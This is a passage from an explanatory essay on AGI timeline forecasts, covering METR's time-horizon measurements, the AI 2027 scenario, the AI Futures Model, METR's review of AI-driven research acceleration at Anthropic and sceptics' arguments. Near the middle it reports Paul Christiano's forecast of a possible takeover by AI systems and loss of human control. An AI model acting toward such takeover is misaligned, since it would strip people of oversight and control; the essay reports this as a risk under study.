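The researcher Tom Davidson later built a model that kept a target of this kind but let AI speed up the research that produces better AI. With his original settings, the model gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and that the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

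These models all depend on a target that nobody can check in advance. By 2025 forecasters had an alternative, because AI systems had become good enough at real work for researchers to measure how much they could do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary test scores make poor trend lines because AI systems soon answer nearly everything correctly, and scores on the harder tests that researchers then write can't be compared with the old ones. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by using human working time as a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 fragments of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight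 hours.

The measurement works like this:

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%.
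5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line.

The horizon is the time a *person* needs for the task, which the AI may finish in minutes. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work unattended for 16 hours, or that it succeeds at every shorter task.

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3.1 hours for 80% success. If we treat the 16 hours as exact, a curve of METR's type through those two points gives the following chances of success.

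| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 32% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2% |

The bottom of this table is guesswork, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Few of its tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, so when a model does well on most of the set, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks, and one more success or failure among them can change it a lot. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people for days or weeks of work to find out how long each one takes.

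METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that most of the new estimates fell within the old ones' margins of error, though the growth trend looked a little different. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, which multiplies the horizon roughly tenfold in a year. Over the period from 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it was closer to seven months.

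### From sixteen hours to a working year

If AGI needs to handle projects that would take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, then going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or nearly seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about 28 months. The next table repeats the calculation for a slower doubling time and for higher standards of reliability. Its last row uses the four-minute figure from the fitted curve and assumes the curve keeps its shape.

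| Starting point in May 2026 | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| 4 minutes at 99% success | 14.8 | 59 months (April 2031) | 104 months (January 2035) |

The same measurements therefore support dates more than six years apart, depending on which past trend continues and how often the AI is allowed to fail. An employer who can easily check the work and run the AI again might accept a 50% failure rate, but nobody would accept it for a year-long project whose faults only show at the end.

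The choice of 2,000 hours is also arbitrary, like Kurzweil's billion. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear way to tell success from failure, and AI companies put a great deal of effort into that kind of work. A review on the blog emptysqua.re highlights the 16 kinds of "messiness" listed in METR's paper, such as mistakes that can't be undone and results that are hard to measure. Messiness hurts AI systems' performance more than people's, although METR found that AI systems improve at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The people METR timed were experts in the field but new to the particular program. An employee who already knew the program might have been faster, so a 16-hour horizon could be much shorter if measured against that employee's time.

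The trend could speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project expects that growth in spending, chips, energy or skilled staff may slow, which would make the forecast dates later, while AI that speeds up AI research would make them earlier. It also argues that the doublings should get easier, because an AI able to outperform people at tasks of *every* length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

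*METR Time Horizons* sensibly concludes that at least one of three things is true: AI systems will max out these tests without being AGI, the recent pace will slow markedly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has to accept at least one of the first two.

### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. The company first builds an AI that can do all its programming. Its researchers can then try out ideas much faster, so they soon have an AI that is better than they are at research as a whole. That AI then improves itself, and the company has superintelligence around the end of 2027. *AI 2027* adds dates to Good's argument and has machines take over programming before other intellectual work, because AI companies need programming themselves and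 a computer can check much of the result.

The story was based on a model whose median dates for a superhuman programmer fell in 2027 and 2028. One version extended METR's trend, assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In 2025 the blogger titotal, one of the critics who spotted the error in the LEAP report, objected that the forecast depended mostly on this curve and that there was little evidence for it.

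A simple calculation shows how strong the assumption is. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. The total never passes 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months from *any* starting point. A 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months. A one-second horizon, about the time it takes to spot a typing error, would reach 2,000 hours in 36 months, only 15 months later, even though it starts almost 60,000 times shorter. Because the forecast barely depends on how good today's AI is, measurements of today's AI can't give it much support.

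The model's builders kept a faster-than-exponential curve in the version they released in December 2025 because they argue that the trend must become infinite eventually. That is a reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% is the right amount. They accept that the issue is confusing and let users choose a steady exponential or something slower. Their rebuilt model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because they changed how they calculated the speed-up that AI gives to research before it can do all the coding.

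By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which lists two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. First, nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Second, people disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve that their predictions can differ vastly. Because of these weaknesses, the three forecasters looked for other things to measure.

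### The AI Futures Model

The rebuilt model keeps Cotra's framework, which sets a target in effective compute and projects when companies will reach it. Its builders base the target on the performance of existing AI systems, whereas Cotra based it on the brain. They are unsure of most of the inputs, so they run the calculation many times with different values. Some values come from data, and the rest, they acknowledge, are intuitive guesses. Each run has three stages.

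The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*. A company with this AI would rather have no human researchers than have a team of the world's best and no AI. The two AIs differ in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage the AI does all the research, and the question is how fast it improves.

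Automated coding can't sustain the process by itself, because even when an AI writes code at almost no cost, researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on the company's limited number of computers. Better research taste, the ability to choose experiments well, partly offsets this limit by letting researchers learn more from the same number of experiments. The model's outcome in the third stage therefore depends largely on whether the AI's taste, which improves as the AI advances, improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas as the easy ones run out. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra computers, and the result is an explosion. Otherwise, progress slows until the company can add more computing power. The model's simulated runs include both outcomes. Good's argument was missing this premise about difficulty.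 In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

#### Three ways to set the first date

Since August 2026, the forecasters have used three anchors to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One is still the time horizon, and another is revenue, on the theory that customers pay more for AI that can do more. In an earlier, cruder version of the revenue method, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the leading companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion, growing about fourfold each year, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. No industry has ever sustained such growth, and it is unclear how much revenue an automated coder should bring in. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months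 the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), adds that revenue growth recently accelerated because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, and that Anthropic's growth may now slow to the rate of the field as a whole.

Their favourite is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who generally expects the fastest progress of the three, used these values in August:

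- an uplift of 2 today, so the part above 1 is 1
- an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, so the part above 1 has to reach 19
- a doubling time of five months

Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The weak input is today's uplift, because estimates of it vary widely. In an experiment comparing developers working with and without AI, METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considers unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which removed the people who benefit most from it (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it had trouble measuring the time of developers who run several AI agents at once. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4.

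With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if the uplift is 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4. The doubling time matters just as much. In Anthropic's surveys, the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months because part of that rise came from one unusually strong model and because other researchers he respects thought the pace was slower.

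METR's 2026 survey of people who use AI at work gives another reason for caution, because respondents did not expect the trend that the model assumes. They thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. By these estimates, the value added by AI more than tripled in the first year, from 30% to 100%, but would grow by only half in the second, to 150%. However, value isn't the same as coding speed, and people may be poor at forecasting exponential growth.

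Counting code doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled under every economic model he tried. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI systems can easily write long-winded code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

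Lifland and his co-authors found it mildly encouraging that the three anchors gave similar dates. The agreement is weak support for those dates at best, because the same three people chose the settings for all three anchors. They also adjusted the results by judgement, and their final forecasts for the automated coder were far apart.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
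|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Even among three forecasters who share a model, the median dates span more than two years, and the late ends of their ranges span forty years.

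### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an estimate, made from inside Anthropic, of how much AI might be speeding up AI research. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to employees, training data and test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

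Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's conclusions ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration was due to AI.

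The public evidence comes mainly from an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Part of this result comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR saw three of them, which finished training between July and October. Based on the public models alone, someone could still have argued that one of those, Mythos, was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

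The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may depend less than others on practice for the tests. METR also cautions that progress on tasks a computer can grade may not carry over to work it can't.

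Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation at a faster rate, which would have been the most obvious alternative explanation, but there are others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration from a new technique like that eventually ends, whereas AI that helps to build better AI could keep accelerating progress. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

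In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

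#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. The full version was about a hundred pages long. The cuts included the detailed description of the data METR had seen, the more precise estimates of acceleration and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go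 faster.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for a forecast, because readers can't examine the evidence on whether the past year's doubled pace will continue. That depends on whether the company runs short of ideas, data or computing power. METR wrote that it had seen no sign that a serious shortage was coming in the next twelve months, but added that it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times as more information came in.

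METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR said the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

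### The November 2026 forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

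They first convert METR's figures into a speed-up due to AI alone, which they put at 1.7. One way to get there is to take the measured rate of 1.9 and credit AI with 80% of the 0.9 above 1. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true rate is 1.3, about 1.3 if it is the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and 2.6 if it is 3.

Speeding up progress 1.7 times takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. If progress rose with the square root of both labour and computing power, for example, labour would have to become 2.9 times as productive to speed progress up 1.7 times. The authors now estimate that the real world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August they had thought it was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace.

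They then estimate the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
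| A simple model of self-improvement by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these six sources is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and its employees, test scores and internal ratings could all be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's date also applies only if AI can set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

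The February 2027 date in the last row depends on a result that the model had made very unlikely. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. To get the new date, the authors discard all the simulated futures that don't match this speed-up and take the median of the rest. This is the correct way to learn from a surprise if the model is right about how AI progress works. But when a result is this unlikely under a model, there is a good chance that the model is wrong, and then the few matching runs may not be a good guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November climb more steeply than that.

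The simplest method in the table is more persuasive because it still gives 2027 without needing the acceleration to continue, only the recent rate. But it assumes that research taste improves steadily and can be placed on a scale from today's AI to the best human researcher. That scale depends heavily on judgement, and many of the people who expect AGI to take decades doubt that AI is as far along it as this method assumes.

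Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI under human control, also gave a very short forecast in November, over three days of talks and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until they have much better safety and security. The forecast is striking partly because Christiano had earlier written one of the best-known arguments that AI would take off slowly. However, he was forecasting a possible loss of control, which could come before or after the arrival of a superhuman researcher.

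Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. He had expected METR to find roughly what it found, so the report changed his forecast less than it changed the AI Futures Project's. He also points out that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can produce a very large error in the predicted date.

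## Why do others expect AGI to take decades?

Many people who expect AGI in the 2040s or later have seen the same trend lines as those who expect it in 2027. They give several reasons for the later dates. Today's methods may lack something that more computing power can't supply. AI that speeds up AI research may run short of chips, experiments or data. Test scores may exaggerate how well AI does ordinary work. If any of these is right, AGI could come much later. They also cite slow adoption by firms and institutions, but that would delay AGI's effects rather than AGI itself.

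### Do current methods lack something essential?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. One question was whether scaling up current approaches, which mostly means training bigger models with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

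People often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far off, but the question wasn't about dates. Someone who expects the missing idea in 2028 would give the same answer as someone who doesn't expect it this century. "Current approaches" also keep changing. Companies no longer rely on scale alone and now use trial and error to train reasoning models.

The best-known critics disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks learning to predict text is the wrong foundation. In his view, a human-level system would need a model of the physical world, learned largely from sight and other senses, so that it could predict the effects of its actions before taking them. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still saw no viable path from language models to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary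 Marcus thinks neural networks handle problems like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine them with explicit, rule-based reasoning.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave more practical reasons in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI agents couldn't use a computer reliably or keep learning on the job, so people had to teach them the same things again. He thought these problems would take about a decade to solve, which puts AGI around 2035. That is later than AI companies tend to predict, but seven years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's date for machines that can do every task.

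Results since then have weakened Marcus's objection the most. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in its standard setup, and 99.9% with added software, partly designed by OpenAI, that manages the information available to the model. A system that could only handle problems like its training data should not have improved so much on this test. The higher score with the added software does support Karpathy's point about memory, though customers may not care which part of a product provides the memory.

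*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof originally took up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the proof stands, it's hard to maintain that current methods can't produce original reasoning. Yet the same newsletter calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. An AI can practise proofs millions of times and learn from each failure because a computer can check them, but nothing can reliably check whether an essay is good.

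The argument is much weaker now than it was in 2025. It is strongest for learning on the job and for judging work that no program can grade. LeCun's point about the physical world also hasn't been refuted, since neither games nor proofs test it. How much that point matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, so an AI that can't load a dishwasher could still meet it.

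### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Good's argument is missing a premise about how hard each improvement is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn that premise into something a company could measure. The paper examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, and calls this "self-sustaining acceleration".

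In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on three quantities:

- **The return on research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. So a given percentage increase in effort has brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
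- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

For the loop to continue, those 6.5 points must also increase research effort about 2.7 times. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to increase it by at least 15%.

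Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with a different model. Spread over those 16 points, that is about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average may be lower. But the current return could be higher than the average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing.

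METR's later estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, is consistent with a loop that can't sustain itself, because such a loop can still double the pace. At 9% per point, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each unit of progress then leads to another 0.6 units, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, towards a total of 2.5. In the simplest version of the model, if staff and computing power keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at 2.5 times its old speed. A lasting doubling would need a loop only half as strong as a self-sustaining one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic was using more computing power during the period METR studied, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if outside resources stood still.

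Other evidence from inside Anthropic poses more of a problem for the view that the loop is weak. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold productivity gain in METR's report is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled while the model's score rose by less than about five points, the gain in effort would exceed 15% per point. But both productivity figures are staff members' own estimates, and METR gave them very little weight.

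METR's estimate is evidence against the view that shortages were already preventing AI from speeding up research. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*. METR's findings two months later concerned a different company and well-specified tasks, so Naam could still be right about open-ended research. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

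#### Where the shortages could come from

The most obvious bottleneck is the wait for experiments to run, which the AI Futures Model includes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training of models. One study of how well extra researchers can replace extra computing power was inconclusive.

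Some algorithms work only in very large training runs. If most future improvements are like this, AI could invent many of them but gain little until its developer bought more chips. Computing power could also become harder to add. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Data might be another limit, because some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in choosing and producing training data.

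Even a real acceleration might stop. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power needed for that step to a hundredth, the total falls to 50.5% of what it was. Training becomes almost twice as efficient, but further work on the same step achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it could look like the beginning of an explosion while it lasted.

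The acceleration could also be real but narrow. The loop can continue as long as AI gets better at AI research, which has many tasks that a computer can grade, even if AI gets no better at law or nursing. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people target it. But narrow progress could spread. An AI trying only to raise its test scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

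Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind the paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of these possible limits is not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The case for decades is therefore weaker than it may appear, because it needs a bottleneck that lasts that long. A shortage that companies overcome in two years would barely change the date.

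### Why real work may be harder than tests

Understanding AI points out that most AI tests use tasks that are clearly defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much human work is none of these. Good scores have misled people before. According to Second Thoughts, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that even the latest models seldom succeed at complicated debugging, though they generally do better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of code.

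The most detailed argument for a late date on these grounds comes from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, or around 2045, and about a 30% chance of it within ten years. He considered this forecast aggressive by most people's standards but cautious within the field of AI.

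No test measures progress towards automating all remote work, so Erdil used revenue as a proxy. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do from home, then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, would reach that level. The answer depends almost entirely on whether Nvidia's growth slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

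Nvidia's recent results allow a partial check. Fortune reported revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. That is equivalent to about $385 billion a year, and the last column below repeats Erdil's method from that point. The middle row assumes that the next doubling takes a year and that the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil thought most plausible.

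| If Nvidia's revenue... | Time to $20 trillion, from April 2025 (Erdil) | Time to $20 trillion, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing by the same percentage | 7–8 years | 5–6 years (about 2032) |
| grows more slowly after each doubling | Decades | About 16 years (2042) |
| grows by the same amount each year | Centuries | About 100 years |

The slowdown that Erdil expected had not arrived by the summer of 2026. He had seen revenue rising by a steady amount each quarter since 2023, but in the year after he observed this, that amount more than doubled. This favours earlier dates, although one good year is weak evidence about the next five. Revenue is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. If firms are slow to adopt AI, revenue could stay low for years after AI becomes able to do the work. Some of the delay Erdil expects may therefore be in AGI's effects rather than its arrival.

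Erdil's other reasons are about ability and cost. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Evolution had a long time to make people good at seeing, moving and dealing with each other, but no time to make them good at long division. Erdil writes that computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at jobs such as researching a report on the web. He expects AI's advantage in speed and price to shrink as it takes on more of what people do well.

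He therefore thinks that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains that do it now. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8 × 10²⁴ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth as much. If prices keep falling at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on chips, in 20 years it could have around ten times the computing power of all human brains.

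This calculation assumes that each AI worker replaces roughly one human worker. It leaves out the possibility that AI systems far smarter than any human might find better algorithms or chip designs, and so need much less computing power. Erdil considered a runaway improvement in software, but gave only about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold within a decade while the supply of chips barely grew. He acknowledged that his arguments against it were "not very strong".

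METR's estimate is far below a tenfold acceleration, so it doesn't show that he was wrong about that. It is a more serious problem for his expectation that progress in algorithms would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that AI is responsible for most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, this acceleration has begun much earlier than he expected.

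### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the world over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people will have to turn it into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work, as happened with earlier inventions. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

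The stages proceed at different speeds. A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital can't redesign its wards or retrain its staff that often. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay illustrate the stages with examples from software. A language model is a new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes later, when people change what they do because of the technology, for example by making software tailored to each person.

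Electric power shows why the last stage can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because the machines still stood in rows around a central shaft. Although the motors were good enough years earlier, the big gains came only after decades, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest, taking decades, in fields where mistakes are dangerous or costly, because organisations and regulators there want evidence from real use before they allow wider use. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores can predict economic effects. Passing a law exam, for example, doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's daily work, such as finding out what a client wants or persuading the other side to settle.

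They also doubt some claims about what AI could become. In the essay's outline, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But someone can reject that view and still accept their argument about adoption.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander makes two separate forecasts. The first is for AGI, which he defines as AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The second is for the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI actually *does* half of knowledge work. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If AGI came in 2034 and the gap were ten years, AI would not be doing half of knowledge work until 2044.

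Someone can also consistently expect AGI to arrive soon but spread slowly. Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. A person who expects AGI in 2027, but thinks it will spread at the same speed, should expect half of knowledge work to be automated around 2047. This person agrees with the AI Futures Project about when the technology will arrive and with Narayanan and Kapoor about when it will change the economy.

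Alexander expects AI to spread faster than the computer did, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. More fundamentally, AGI differs from earlier inventions because it could help firms adopt it. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AGI could help to rewrite a firm's procedures, connect its databases and train its staff. It would help much less where the obstacle is a law, a licence or a customer who wants to deal with a person. The history of electricity may therefore be a good guide to AGI's adoption in hospitals and courts, but a poor one for a small software company.

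An AI that can do someone's tasks also can't necessarily replace that person. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a writer predicts when AI will do specific tasks from his job well enough for him to use the results. One task is to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. His forecasts include a 50% chance of success by mid-2028, but he doesn't expect to lose his job by early 2029.

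Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself. If customers buy less, AI companies have less to spend on chips, and progress may slow. The effect has probably been small so far because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, investors provide most of the money these companies spend. It would become much larger if investors lost patience.

### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. They argue that expecting either very rapid growth or human extinction should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, and when fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

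A standard formula in economics links the two:

*real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × expected growth)*

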